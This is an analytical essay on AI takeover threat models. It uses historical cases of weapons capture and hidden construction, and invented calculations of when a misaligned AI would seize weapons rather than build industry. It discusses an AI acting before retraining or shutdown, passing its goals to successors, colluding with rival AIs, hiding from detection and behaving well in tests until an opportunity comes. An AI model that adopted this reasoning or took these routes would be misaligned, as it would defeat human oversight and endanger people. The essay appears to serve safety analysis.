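Germany occupied the Czech lands in March 1939 without a battle, because the Czechoslovak president, under threat of bombing, told his army not to resist. Six weeks later Hitler boasted that Germany had captured more than 2,000 artillery pieces and a million rifles, as well as the tanks and shells in the table. He had reason to exaggerate, and many of the tanks were old or tiny, but about 220 of the better ones went to German units.

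The factories were more valuable to Germany than the stocks of weapons. A plant in Prague had just started on an order of 150 tanks for the Czechoslovak army. Germany took these and kept ordering more until mid-1942, by which time the plant had made about 1,400 in all. Under the two-question test, the first 150 count as captured and the other 1,250 or so as newly built.

Germany attacked France and the Low Countries in May 1940 with about 2,440 tanks, of which 334 (14 per cent) were Czech designs. Many of the German designs were light tanks with only machine guns or a small cannon, so Czech models made up about a third of the tanks with a gun of 37 millimetres or more. They were also the main strength of three of Germany's ten armoured divisions.

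This is probably the most successful capture of an arms industry in modern history, and it required very little force. Nobody destroyed the machine tools, engineers and workers stayed in their jobs under the occupation, and suppliers kept delivering parts. Germany already had an army that could train crews and an industry that could supply whatever was missing.

Captured equipment was harder to keep running once its factory had stopped making it. One of the two Czech tank models was already out of production, so mechanics had to strip broken tanks to repair others, and the last of the model wore out in Russia in the winter of 1941. Lorries caused more trouble, because the German army invaded the Soviet Union with vehicles from all over occupied Europe. The historian Martin van Creveld, in *Supplying War*, counts about 2,000 types and says that one of the three army groups needed more than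 a million different spare parts.

### Ships on the harbour floor

The French fleet at Toulon shows how an owner can defeat an otherwise successful capture by destroying the weapons. After France's defeat in 1940, its government kept much of the navy in port, and Admiral Darlan ordered the crews to sink their ships if any foreign power tried to seize them. Germany occupied southern France in November 1942, after the Allies landed in North Africa, but at first left Toulon alone. German tanks entered the base before dawn on 27 November. They lost time at the gates and in the maze of dockyards, while the crews opened valves and set off explosive charges. The French sank 77 vessels, including three battleships and seven cruisers. Germany took some small craft, most of them damaged.

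Destroying the fleet took only a few hours, but it followed more than two years of preparation and required standing orders, crews on board and enough warning to act. The French admirals also had to accept losing the ships for good, which is hard for owners to do. In 1940, a French squadron in Algeria had refused a British ultimatum to join Britain, disarm or scuttle. Britain feared that Germany would get the ships and opened fire, killing nearly 1,300 French sailors. A third party may therefore destroy weapons that their owners hesitate to destroy.

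Owners can ruin industry in the same way. In August 1942 German troops reached the Soviet oilfield at Maikop. Fuel was Germany's worst shortage, but Soviet engineers had already wrecked the wells and removed the equipment, and the Germans got almost no oil before they retreated a few months later. They had brought a brigade of oil specialists, but the specialists could not make up for the missing machinery.

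Half-hearted attempts to destroy weapons may only delay their use by the side that captures them. When Port Arthur, a Russian naval base in China, surrendered to Japan in January 1905, five battleships remained there. Four lay sunk in the shallow harbour, and Japan raised and repaired them all. The captain of the fifth, the *Sevastopol*, had sunk it in deep water, and Japan never recovered it.

### Japan bought its fleet first

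Meiji Japan began with almost no modern navy and bought one, mostly from Britain. In 1895 it captured a German-built Chinese battleship. During its war with Russia, mines sank two of its six British-built battleships on a single day in May 1904, and no yard in Japan could replace them. The Japanese army fired more shells in one day at the battle of Nanshan than in its entire previous war with China, and had to order more from foreign firms.

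Japan captured two more Russian battleships at sea in May 1905, which brought the total to six. None of the six helped to win the war. Repairs to the raised ships lasted until 1907 or later, and by then Britain had launched the *Dreadnought*, which made every older battleship obsolete. Large captured weapons can be worth less than they look, because they may need long repairs and be outdated by the time they are ready to use.

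In the same month as that battle, a Japanese yard began work on *Satsuma*, the first battleship built in Japan, using a good deal of imported British material. She took almost five years to complete. Japan ordered its last large warship from Britain in 1910. Its engineers had learned how to build warships from such purchases, and they built the ship's three sisters at home from the same design.

### How far the pattern holds

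The Chinese Communists and the Islamic State fit the pattern reasonably well. Both captured most of their heavy weapons and later made ammunition on a large scale. The other cases differ from the pattern in important ways.

In Myanmar, rebels made weapons before they captured them, because they needed some weapon, however bad, to overrun an army post and take better ones. Weapons from the Chinese workshops of the 1930s and the Viet Minh's grenades partly served the same purpose. Capture is therefore seldom strictly the first step, and the first large capture usually follows a period of small-scale manufacture.

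Unlike the rebels, the two states produced heavy weapons. Japan eventually built battleships, the heaviest weapons of the time, and Germany built tanks throughout. They could do this because they held secure territory. Building a battleship requires a shipyard that the enemy will not reach for five years, while grenades can be made in a shed. Rebel movements make ammunition partly because they can't make anything else before someone finds the workshop.

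Foreign supply is the largest omission from the choice between capturing arms and making them, and it appears in all six cases. It provided the most important weapons for the Viet Minh and Japan, and it replaced captured weapons for the Islamic State when captures ran out. Even the factories in Mosul and Dalian depended on something from abroad. Rifles, chemicals and Soviet protection can't be measured in a common unit, so the share of each source is a matter of judgement. But foreign supply accounted for much of what won these wars.

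All six cases are consistent with a narrower claim, that capture can give a force weapons it could not have built but rarely keeps those weapons supplied. To keep them supplied, the force needs its own factories, someone else's factories, or repeated victories that let it capture more supplies.

### Where an AI would be in a different position

Every rebel movement has people to do its physical work. The Chinese Communists took in hundreds of thousands of surrendered soldiers along with their equipment, so captured guns often came with people who knew how to fire them. The Islamic State could send recruits to cast shells from old engines. An AI would need a machine or a human helper for each of these tasks, even if the weapons it captured could fly themselves.

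In other respects, an AI would be better off than any rebel group. The Islamic State had an advanced tank that it apparently could not keep running. An AI that could copy itself might assign an expert to every model of equipment in every depot, even if there were 2,000 types of lorry. Those experts would still need someone to make spare parts such as gearboxes. Human rebels have usually been short of specialists rather than labour, whereas an AI would be short of labour, at least until it had capable robots.

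Rebels also hide among people. A guerrilla can bury a rifle and go back to the fields, and neighbours may feed him and keep quiet. Copies of an AI could hide on ordinary servers, perhaps more easily than a man can hide in a village. A captured howitzer or a foundry can't be hidden in either way, whoever controls it. Rebels who lose their heavy weapons can begin again with small ones, but an AI would need robots or human allies to do the same.

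Foreign supply may be the hardest part of the record to apply to AI. China armed the Viet Minh because it wanted a friendly neighbour, and the United States armed Syrian rebels to weaken a hostile government. Both thought they understood what the recipients wanted. A government that knew it was arming a misaligned AI would need a stronger reason, such as the advanced technology that Shulman's early-acting AI offers to countries that have fallen behind. A deceived government might need no special reason, since it could send arms to what it believed was an ally or a company, much as American weapons reached a group that the United States was bombing.

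Destroying weapons or industry to keep them from being captured would also work differently against an AI. The French could sink their fleet because sailors were aboard to open the valves. An uncrewed ship might have nobody aboard to scuttle it, and the AI might block a remote order to do so. Owners could still bomb the ship from outside, and they would probably hesitate less than the British did, since no former allies would be on board. Wrecked industry would be a worse loss for an AI that had won but could not yet maintain itself. It would be in a position like Germany's at Maikop, where the Germans had plenty of expertise but no working oil wells.

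The distinction between durable weapons and expendable ammunition is also becoming less useful. A howitzer can fire thousands of shots, but a small attack drone is destroyed when it hits its target. An AI that captured 100,000 of these drones and used them as fast as Ukraine has made them, about 5,500 a day, would run out in roughly 18 days.

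## Time and the risk of being caught

An AI with captured drones might have to win within days, whereas an AI that built its own industry would have to keep people from stopping it for years. The longer a plan takes, the more chances people have to discover it. How much this favours capture depends on what people would see in each case and whether they would act on it.

People might notice construction, such as new factories, machines and power lines. They might notice that they have lost control of a system when it ignores commands or runs on computers where nobody installed it. Or they might recognise hostile intent, for example by catching an AI planning to disarm them. People could notice any one of these without the others. A new factory usually belongs to an ordinary company, and a drone fleet that stops responding may only have a software fault. Researchers could also catch a model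 plotting before it had built or seized anything.

An AI that builds in secret risks having its construction sites discovered for as long as the build-up lasts. An AI that seizes existing weapons has nothing to construct, so people may not notice until the weapons stop obeying them, or even later. OpenAI, for instance, noticed its agents' attack on Hugging Face only six days after it had ended. The AI would still have to prepare by gaining access to command systems and learning how they worked, perhaps with help from human accomplices, and a log entry or a nervous accomplice could expose the plan.

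With authorised building, the AI has to hide only its intent, because people already know about the sites and approve of them.

### Fordow and the Chinese silo fields

On 21 September 2009, Iran wrote to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN body that inspects nuclear sites, to say that it was building a second uranium enrichment plant. The plant was at Fordow, near Qom. Four days later, American officials said in the White House's *Background Briefing by Senior Administration Officials on Iranian Nuclear Facility* (2009) that Iran had recently learned the site was no longer secret. They had known about it for several years and had kept watching while they gathered proof that it was an enrichment plant. It had room for about 3,000 centrifuges, which they considered too few to make commercial sense but enough to produce material for one or two bombs a year.

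Iran said that construction of the Qom enrichment plant had begun in the second half of 2007. But the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2009) notes that satellite images showed work at the site between 2002 and 2004 and again from 2006. In *Satellite Imagery Narrows Qom Enrichment Facility Construction Start Date*, Brannan estimates that construction of the plant began between January 2006 and June 2007, and thinks the tunnel entrances visible in 2004 and 2005 were probably not yet part of it. By that estimate, the plant had been under construction for 27 to 44 months when Iran disclosed it.

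The discovery came well before the plant could operate. When inspectors visited in October 2009, they found pipes and cables in place but no centrifuges, and Iran did not plan to start the plant until 2011. Even so, Iran finished it and was enriching uranium there by early 2012. The United States bombed it in June 2025, almost sixteen years after the disclosure.

Outsiders found China's new missile silos faster, using pictures that anyone could buy. Warrick reported in *China Is Building More Than 100 New Missile Silos* on 30 June 2021 that the researcher Decker Eveleth had spotted 119 construction sites in the desert near Yumen. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *A Closer Look at China’s Missile Silo Construction*, the first shelters there had gone up between March and October 2020, so the work had been visible for eight to sixteen months. A second field, near Hami, was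 less than five months old when Matt Korda's discovery of it became public on 26 July. Korda's organisation, the Federation of American Scientists, estimated in *China Is Building A Second Nuclear Missile Silo Field* that the field would hold about 110 silos.

China had covered most of the holes with inflatable domes, which protect fresh concrete from cold and sandstorms and hide the details from satellites. But the domes also helped analysts recognise the project, because they had already seen similar shelters at a missile training area.

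In both countries, outsiders saw the construction before they were sure of its purpose. American officials spent years confirming what Fordow was for. Months after the silo fields became public, the Federation of American Scientists still called them "suspected" silos, and nobody outside China knew how many would hold missiles. The United States responded mainly by expressing concern and inviting China to talk (Bugos and Masterson, 2021, *New Chinese Missile Silo Fields Discovered*). The Pentagon later judged that China had probably completed the fields in 2022.

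These cases allow a very rough estimate of how quickly outsiders expose large hidden projects. The three sites were under construction for a total of 40 to 65 months before the public learned of them. That is one disclosure every 13 to 22 months, or a chance of about 5 to 8 per cent a month. The sample is badly biased because it cannot include projects that nobody has found. The silo fields were also unusually conspicuous, with more than a hundred identical sites in a grid across hundreds of square kilometres of empty desert. On the other hand, American intelligence knew about Fordow well before the public did.

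### What satellites can see of AI data centres

Analysts now use the same methods on AI companies. For *AI data centers*, a public database updated in November 2026, Epoch AI's researchers track the largest sites using satellite images, building permits, news reports and company disclosures. From these they estimate each site's power capacity, computing capacity and cost, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*. Cooling equipment is especially useful because AI chips give off so much heat that the equipment spreads across roofs and around the edges of the buildings, where satellites can see it, according to TechSpot.

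Large AI data centers are hard to miss. Epoch AI lists Colossus 2 in Memphis as the largest, at 1,246 megawatts. According to GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026), companies take from just over a year to about 3.6 years to bring such sites into operation, which leaves plenty of time to photograph them. Some observers also have a commercial reason to keep watching. The research firm SemiAnalysis sells its own satellite-based tracking to companies, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*.

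The database's coverage is incomplete, however. When it launched in November 2025, its 13 American sites held only about 15 per cent of the AI computing power that manufacturers had delivered worldwide, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. It has since grown to include 15 sites in Texas alone. But its researchers study companies that apply for permits and announce their plans. Someone trying to hide a data centre would do neither, and might spread the chips among many ordinary buildings.

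Satellite images are also good evidence only of construction. An analyst can estimate how many chips a building holds but cannot see which model they run or whether that model still obeys its owners. A robot factory would be even harder to identify, because from above it could look like any other large shed.

### An invented model of discovery

In a simple model, a secret build-up is more likely to be discovered and stopped the longer it takes. If, as an illustration, people have a 3 per cent chance of discovering and stopping it each month, its chance of surviving t months is 0.97 to the power t. It would have a 31 per cent chance of failing within 12 months and a 67 per cent chance within 36.

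Now suppose that an attempt to seize existing weapons would fail 40 per cent of the time. Building is safer for the AI only as long as its chance of survival stays above 60 per cent. The limit is therefore

t = ln 0.6 ÷ ln 0.97

or about 17 months. If the monthly risk were 1.5 per cent, the AI would have about 34 months. The table gives the limit in months for other invented values.

| Monthly chance that people discover and stop the build-up | If seizure fails 20% of the time | 40% | 60% | 80% |
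|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | 15 | 34 | 61 | 106 |
| 3% | 7 | 17 | 30 | 53 |
| 6% | 4 | 8 | 15 | 26 |

Doubling the monthly risk of being caught roughly halves the time the AI can spend building before seizing weapons becomes the safer choice. Better protection for existing weapons lengthens that time, because it makes seizure riskier. If seizure failed 80 per cent of the time instead of 40, the AI could build for 53 months at the 3 per cent monthly risk.

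The thousandfold growth in robots in the earlier example would not fit within 17 months. Even if the number of robots doubled every three months, the build-up would take 30 months and fail 60 per cent of the time. If it doubled every year, the build-up would fail 97 per cent of the time. Secretly making enough small drones for an attack might fit within 17 months.

A seizure also takes time to prepare. If preparation took six months at the same 3 per cent monthly risk, the limit for building would rise by six months, to about 23, because both plans would have to go undetected for that long.

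The chance of discovery would probably rise as the build-up grew. If it were 0.5 per cent a month in the first year, when there was little to see, 3 per cent in the second and 10 per cent in the third, the limit would be about two years, and a three-year build-up would fail 82 per cent of the time. Growth by doubling makes this worse for the AI, because it would build most of its factories in the final, riskiest period.

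#### What the model leaves out

Each attempt in the model either succeeds or fails completely. In reality, people might close one factory and miss another, or an AI might capture three command systems out of six. Part of a robot industry could still be useful to the AI, but if it seized less than a decisive share of the command systems, it would face an army that knew it was under attack.

The AI also gets only one attempt. If it could try to seize weapons twice, with independent chances of success, both attempts would fail only 16 per cent of the time, and a build-up would have to finish in less than six months to be safer. A second try seems unlikely after an open attack, because people would be trying to shut the AI down. But an AI could build in secret and keep a seizure in reserve in case somebody found the factory. With a 36-month build-up, its overall chance of failure would be 0.67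 × 0.4, or 27 per cent, compared with 40 per cent for seizing weapons immediately. The reserve plan would help much less if people secured their weapons as soon as they found a suspicious factory. If the seizure then failed 80 per cent of the time, the overall chance of failure would be 53 per cent.

The model's most important omission is the possibility that outsiders detect a build-up but don't stop it. Its 3 per cent figure combines the chance of finding the build-up with the chance of stopping it. Outsiders found Fordow and the silo fields, but nobody stopped either project before completion. If those cases were typical, satellite detection would pose little risk to an AI.

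Iran and China probably aren't typical cases, since governments hesitated partly because both are sovereign states with armed forces. Police could enter an unlicensed factory in Ohio. An AI would be closer to Iran's position if a government sheltered it, or if the factory belonged to a popular company that employed thousands of people. It would also gain time if officials wanted proof of the site's purpose before they acted, as those who watched Fordow did.

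### Why one side might attack early

People who discovered an AI's build-up would have a reason to attack before it was complete, and the AI would have a reason to attack before they did. Political scientists have long studied this problem between states, and Simon Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies their work to AI systems with roughly human-level power. It leaves out vastly stronger systems because they would have no need to bargain with people.

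The theory begins with a puzzle that James Fearon set out in 1995. War destroys things that both sides want, so some peaceful division should leave both better off. Suppose each side has a 50 per cent chance of winning everything, and a war would destroy 20 per cent of it. Each can expect 0.5 × 0.8, or 40 per cent, from fighting, and should prefer any deal that gives it more. But if each side believes its chance is 70 per cent, each will demand at least 56 per cent, and no division can satisfy both.

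Fearon and later Robert Powell argued that war can break out even when the two sides agree about their odds of winning, if those odds are about to change. The rising side cannot credibly promise to keep today's bargain once it is stronger. The declining side may therefore start a preventive war, fighting now to avoid a worse position later.

An invented example shows how large the shift has to be. Suppose people have a 70 per cent chance of defeating an AI this year but only 20 per cent from next year onwards, and that war would permanently destroy 20 per cent of all resources. Over ten years, fighting now would give them an expected 0.7 × 0.8 × 10 = 5.6 years' worth of resources. If they wait, the AI will leave them at most 36 per cent a year after the shift, because it could expect 64 per cent from fighting. Even if it let them have everything in the first year, they would receive only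 1 + 9 × 0.36 = 4.24, so no offer it could make this year would be enough. If their chance of winning fell only to 60 per cent, waiting could be worth as much as 7.12, and a deal would be possible.

Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro, in *Known Unknowns* (2014), add that most large and rapid shifts in power come from deliberate military investment. A rival that can see the investment clearly can deter it by threatening war. If a build-up might stay hidden, a state may arm in secret, hoping to finish before anyone reacts, and its rival may attack on weak evidence for fear of missing a real one. Their main example is the American invasion of Iraq in 2003, after which inspectors found no active nuclear weapons programme.

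Applied to AI, this argument suggests that open building is easier to deter than capture. People could threaten to bomb a large robot industry while it was still growing, and an AI that believed them might never start one. Capture would shift power all at once, with no earlier construction to threaten. Anyone who feared capture would have to restrict military AI in general or disconnect systems that might be harmless. But deterrence works only if people know who is becoming stronger, and people whom an AI has persuaded to pay for the factories think they are the ones gaining power.

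#### Bargaining with an AI

Goldstein thinks both causes of war would be unusually strong between AI and humanity. Neither side would have fought such a war before, and AI benchmark scores are a poor guide to a system's chance of winning one. Many people might also refuse to believe that software could be a serious opponent. AI capabilities may also improve in sudden jumps. Goldstein cites later work by Fearon suggesting that rational opponents can often avoid war by bargaining when power shifts gradually, which makes sudden shifts more dangerous.

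Some of the obvious compromises would change the balance of power. An AI that accepted an off switch would be weaker in every later dispute, and people would be weaker if they let the AI improve itself a little. Goldstein compares this to a quarrel over high ground, which gives whoever holds it a military advantage.

Goldstein also expects such a war to be hard to limit. States sometimes spare each other's cities because each has cities to lose, but an AI may have no civilians or territory to protect. Its data centres may be inside human cities, so people would endanger themselves by attacking the centres. If he is right, discovery becomes more dangerous for everyone, because an AI that expected people to destroy it completely would lose little by launching whatever attack it had ready.

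His proposals include limits on how fast AI capabilities grow, trade between people and AI systems, and political rights or even a territory for AI. These suit a conflict that both sides know about. A hidden AI could not easily start negotiations, because its first offer would reveal that it was outside human control and wanted something. A trustworthy promise of rights might persuade such an AI to come forward, but people would have to make the promise before they knew the AI existed.

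### Whether to act at all

Goldstein starts from AI systems whose goals conflict with ours. Carlsmith asks when such a system would find a takeover attempt worthwhile. In *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* (2024), he compares the system's favourite takeover plan with its best peaceful alternative. The system's choice depends on how satisfied it would be with the alternative, how much it wants what a successful takeover would bring, how much it dislikes what it would have to do to get there, how likely it is to succeed, and how bad it thinks failure would be.

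In a later version, Carlsmith imagines an employee who could steal about $10 million from her company with a 50 per cent chance of getting away with it. If she succeeded, she would have to live abroad under another name. Whether she tries depends on how much she likes her job, how much she wants the money on those terms, whether she objects to stealing, and how much she fears prison.

A simple way to write the comparison is that the AI acts if

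p(A − I) + (1 − p)F > S

where p is the chance of success, A the value of having taken over, I the cost it places on the actions needed, F the value of failure and S the value of the peaceful alternative. Suppose, on an invented scale, that A is 100, I is 10 and S is 50. If failure is worth 0, the AI should act when its chance exceeds 56 per cent. If failure is worth −50, perhaps because people would delete it, the threshold rises to 71 per cent. The seizure in the earlier model, which succeeds 60 per cent of the time, would be worth trying in the first case but not in the second.

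The two routes can differ in every part of this formula. Carlsmith points out that someone who wants to rule a flourishing kingdom may not want it after bombing it to ruins. A seizure fought with missiles could have that drawback, especially if the AI's servers depended on the power stations it hit. A build-up might leave more of the world intact, but it would require years of deception, and the AI would have to care about results that far ahead. Carlsmith treats a long enough time horizon as a condition for any takeover attempt. An AI that cared only about the next twelve months would have no reason to pursue a three-year construction plan, but it might still consider a quick seizure.

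Carlsmith thinks the classic arguments for AI risk avoid most of these trade-offs by assuming that the AI could take over very easily and in many different ways. Such an AI hardly needs to fear failure, and if it objects to one method it can choose another. This criticism seems right for the systems considered here, which might be caught. Imperfect detection can therefore prevent an attempt even if takeover remains possible, provided the AI would rather continue with ordinary work than accept the risk. Carlsmith would call this a combination of controlling the AI's options and shaping its motives, which is also how societies discourage theft.

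### The pressure not to wait

Carlsmith's framework concerns whether an AI would attempt a takeover, but it can be extended to timing by counting a later attempt, which may have a better chance of success, as part of the value of waiting. Suppose a seizure would have a 60 per cent chance of success now and a 90 per cent chance in a year, once the military has automated further. An AI interested only in success should wait if it has more than a two-thirds chance of still being able to act by then, because 0.9 × ⅔ = 0.6.

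An AI's developers might deprive it of the chance to take over without suspecting anything. They could retrain it, after which it might no longer want to take over. For its present goals, that would be as bad as defeat. They could also replace it with a newer model and stop running it. Shulman's early-acting AI faces these risks.

A rival AI could also end the opportunity by taking power first or by exposing the plot to earn people's trust. The two AIs might instead cooperate, as the American and Chinese systems do in *AI 2027*. But Carlsmith notes that an AI needing partners with different goals can expect a smaller share of the result. Such partners could also betray it.

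These pressures affect building more than capture because building takes longer. Adding a 5 per cent monthly chance of retraining or replacement to the invented model's 3 per cent chance of discovery would cut the limit for a build-up from 17 months to about six. It would hardly affect a seizure that needed little preparation.

An AI could escape some of this pressure by passing its goals to its successor, as Agent-4 does when it designs Agent-5. The timing of the older model's shutdown would then matter much less. Developers could also reduce the pressure by promising to preserve old models and perhaps run them again. This would make the peaceful alternative more attractive to an AI that valued its own survival. The promise would have less effect on an AI that mainly wanted to change the world, because a stored copy cannot act.

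Companies often release new models several times a year, so a 30-month build-up would outlast many generations of models. A misaligned model that could not influence its successors might therefore have to choose between giving up and trying to seize power despite poor odds. If it tried and failed, people would learn that an AI had wanted to take over, and they could still do something about the next one.

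## How a military AI race changes the comparison

Rivalry between states could make both routes easier for a misaligned AI. A government that fears another country's AI may buy more weapons that software can command, which leaves more for an AI to capture. It may also approve more robot and arms factories, which lets an AI build industry openly. If it shortens testing and keeps failures secret, people are less likely to catch a misaligned system on either route. These changes would happen at different speeds, since officials can sign a contract within months, but building factories takes years and automating a whole army may take decades.

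A false or exaggerated threat can drive the rivalry. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* warns that states may bring AI into warfare because of dangers that AI sellers have exaggerated, and that the "AI race" itself may be more rhetoric than reality. A misaligned AI advising generals would also have a motive to exaggerate, as Agent-5 does in *AI 2027* when it describes China's weapons to American officers.

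### Why armies might give machines more control

Paul Scharre led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons. In an October 2025 interview with Rodriguez for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, he described an arms race in speed. Warships have had automatic defences since at least the 1980s, because a crew cannot react in time to several incoming missiles. Scharre expects machines to take over more kinds of fighting for the same reason. Robert Work, a former deputy defence secretary, once asked how the United States would respond if its rivals "go to Terminators" that made bad decisions but made them faster.

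Speed mainly helps the capture route. When a military removes people to save time, it leaves fewer who, in Torges's account, can question a corrupted order. Speed would also give people less time to react to a seizure. Scharre compares fast machine combat to share trading, where algorithms have caused sudden crashes. Stock exchanges can suspend trading when prices move too violently, but there is no equivalent way to pause a battle. He thinks two sides might finish exchanging missiles within ten hours, while even a very fast ground invasion would take days. An AI with captured missiles could therefore do enormous damage before people agreed on who was firing them, but it would need much longer to take and hold territory.

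Over the next five to ten years, Scharre expects more drones with slightly more autonomy, but only isolated cases of fully autonomous weapons. He thinks armies might use small drone swarms in 15 to 20 years, and wars too fast for people to manage might come in 30 or 40. Cyberwar is his main exception, since software already operates at that speed. He thinks a takeover by an AI or a small group would probably require armed forces far more automated than today's.

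If Scharre is right, the capture route will remain narrow until at least the 2040s. But he also says that AI keeps surprising him, and that advances he would once have expected by 2040 are already happening. His timetable depends on armies changing slowly, and there is more evidence for that than for any forecast of AI progress.

He believes that an army gains more from working out how to use a technology than from having it first, so he sees the contest largely as one of adoption. In a 2021 article, he argued that military AI was not an arms race in the usual sense, partly because it took up less than 1 per cent of the American defence budget. But an army can depend heavily on AI without spending much on it, because targeting software costs far less than the aircraft and missiles it directs.

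### A million drones

American plans to buy drones have grown quickly. In November 2025 the Army secretary, Daniel Driscoll, told Reuters that the Army aimed to buy at least a million drones within two to three years. It was then buying about 50,000 a year. A Pentagon programme called Drone Dominance planned four rounds of orders for small attack drones, from 30,000 at about $5,000 each in the first round to 150,000 at about $2,300 each in the last. These figures are targets, and the earlier Replicator Initiative had delivered only hundreds of the thousands of drones it promised by its deadline.

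Even if the Army gets its million drones, most may add little to what an AI could capture, because soldiers would still have to launch them and usually fly them. Judging the risk of capture requires knowing how many weapons a single command system could launch and aim without a crew, and nobody seems to publish that figure.

The orders could help the build route more, because the drones have to be manufactured. Buying a million in two to three years means buying seven to ten times as many per year as before. Driscoll also wanted American factories to make the motors, sensors, batteries and circuit boards. Robots use many of the same parts, so the government would be paying for part of a robot industry's supply chain, though not for the precision gears that limit humanoid production.

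*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) reports that arms makers are investing more in AI and forming partnerships with AI companies. The same model might therefore help to design a drone, schedule its production and later direct it in the field. Such an AI would not have to choose between the two routes. It could leave a weakness in the drones while designing them and exploit it after the army received them.

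#### What the American rules require

Senior American officers often say that humans must remain "in the loop", but Scharre points out that this is not official policy. Pentagon Directive 3000.09, revised in 2023, requires weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Some autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials before development and again before fielding. The deputy secretary can waive this review in cases of urgent military need, and an arms race would create many such cases.

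The Cipher Brief's *Breaking Down Our Red October Moment for AI* argues that the directive already sets a high enough standard and that the government should apply it to AI companies' models. It warns against expecting a general model to perform perfectly at targeting, a task it wasn't trained for. Applying the directive would deal with incompetent systems better than with misaligned ones, because a misaligned model could meet a performance standard by hitting the right targets in every test and waiting for a better opportunity to do anything else.

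### What a contract hands over

In August 2026, Omar Khursheed and Alex Turner argued that the military will buy AI and put it in control of weapons, so the AI won't need to break into an arsenal. They also argued that if the AI then behaves strangely, classification will prevent most of the people who might recognise the problem from ever hearing about it.

*Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from the American advocacy group ARI, claims that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once the military has fielded a system. An attentive operator cannot make an opaque model transparent, for example. ARI therefore wants Congress to require evidence of robustness, oversight and explainability before the Pentagon awards a contract. It also wants semi-autonomous operation to be the default, with full autonomy as an exception for particular missions.

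Google's agreement with the Pentagon shows how little control a developer may keep over the military use of its models. According to a Reuters report relayed by Fudan University, Google agreed in April to supply AI models for classified work and for "any lawful government purpose". Under the contract, the models should not be used for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate human supervision, but Google cannot veto the government's lawful operational decisions. There are good democratic reasons for this, since few people would want a company to overrule an elected government in wartime, but the people who know the model best may then have no power to withdraw it.

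Classification also makes AI faults harder to detect and investigate. When a public chatbot misbehaves, thousands of users can report it and outside researchers can try to reproduce the fault. On a secret network, only a few people can read the logs, and they may not be free to discuss them with the developers. The Record's *Pentagon grapples with securing AI as it moves towards autonomous warfare* reports that members of Congress had to press the Pentagon on whether AI had played any part in a deadly strike on an Iranian school. Their questions show that even official overseers can lack basic facts about how the military used AI, though not that AI was at fault.

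Secrecy may also spread beyond the armed forces. Lushenko, Rajan and Badman (2025), in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, see military AI as a threat to the openness of AI research. If governments restricted publication or access to protect a military lead, fewer outsiders could study the models for signs of misalignment.

The secrecy of a military AI race probably helps an AI capture weapons more than it helps one build industry. An AI taking control of a command system would leave most of its traces in logs, which governments can classify, whereas satellites can photograph a large factory. Secrecy could still help a builder hide what the factory makes. Forethought adds that AI systems could develop new weapons without human workers who might blow the whistle.

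Scharre thinks secrets are becoming harder to keep, because anyone who breaks into the right computer can now steal whole archives. This is only partly reassuring, because Chinese spies might learn of a dangerous failure in an American model before most American researchers did and would have little reason to tell them.

#### Will armies really cut corners on testing?

Shorter testing would help an AI on both routes. A misaligned model could be deployed in a command post sooner, and robots with hidden weaknesses could reach customers before an inspector took one apart. Longer testing would require the AI to avoid mistakes for longer, though it wouldn't guarantee discovery, since a careful AI would behave well throughout.

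Armies also have strong reasons not to hurry. In 2003, American Patriot missile batteries with automatic modes were involved in two deadly attacks on friendly aircraft, and commanders who remember such accidents may prefer a slower system they understand. The Record describes military planners who worry about manipulation, poisoned data and unintended behaviour. SIPRI (2026), a Swedish institute that studies armed conflict, looks for ways to reconcile faster purchases with states' promises to use military AI responsibly. This caution should keep out many unreliable weapons, but it offers less protection from a misaligned system that seems reliable, because commanders would have good reason to give it more to do.

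### When both sides depend on AI

An AI that captured one country's armed forces would still face everyone else's. Cotra (2026) argues in *Could a company overpower nations?* that a military race might remove that obstacle. She compares AI to the cars that police need to catch criminals in cars. Developers already use AI to find and patch software flaws because other AI systems can discover so many of them. In the same way, each country's military would eventually depend wholly on AI to protect it from other countries' AI-run militaries. This could happen even if nobody trusted the AI, since a general with serious doubts about it might still believe that refusing it would mean defeat.

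Cotra expects developers to train these systems in broadly similar ways. If that training gave the American military's AI a reason to undermine human control, it would probably give China's AI one too. The two systems might then cooperate to disempower both governments, even if they had different goals.

Cooperation could be attractive to the AIs even though they would have to share control. Suppose, with invented figures, that each AI has a 20 per cent chance of taking over alone, because the other side's forces would resist, and that together they have a 60 per cent chance. If each AI values half the world half as much as the whole, cooperation is worth 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 to each, compared with 0.2 for acting alone. On that assumption, cooperating for an equal share is better than acting alone whenever it more than doubles the chance of success.

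The systems would still have to make a deal and keep it. They would probably run on separate military networks designed to keep the enemy out. Each would also have a reason to betray the other, because an AI that exposed an enemy system's plot would impress its own government and might be given control of more weapons. The OpenAI agents that traded messages during July's attack on Hugging Face all came from one company, so their behavior is weak evidence about whether rivals would cooperate.

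A truce might not require messages. On parts of the Western Front during the First World War, British and German soldiers kept up informal truces by firing at predictable times or aiming to miss. Two AIs could perhaps avoid fighting in a similar way, but coordinating a coup in two countries looks much harder. The soldiers had weeks to learn what the other side would do, and neither group was trying to overthrow its own government on a particular day.

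Steckler rejects the assumption that geopolitical pressure will suddenly make the US military irreversibly reliant on AI. Cotra writes only that militaries would "eventually" become wholly dependent on it, so they could both be right. The difference would matter if AI became powerful enough to attempt a takeover within a few years, because on Steckler's account the army changes slowly and would still have human crews and unconnected helicopters.

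#### A company ahead of everyone else

Cotra also describes a danger that does not require misalignment. The leading AI companies are now within months of one another, but if AI greatly accelerated AI research, a lead of a few months could become a vast gap in ability. With no rival system able to protect them, people might have to rely on the leader's model, such as Claude, for protection against that same model. The leading company could make the government dependent on its model, or keep the model to itself and quickly develop advanced weapons.

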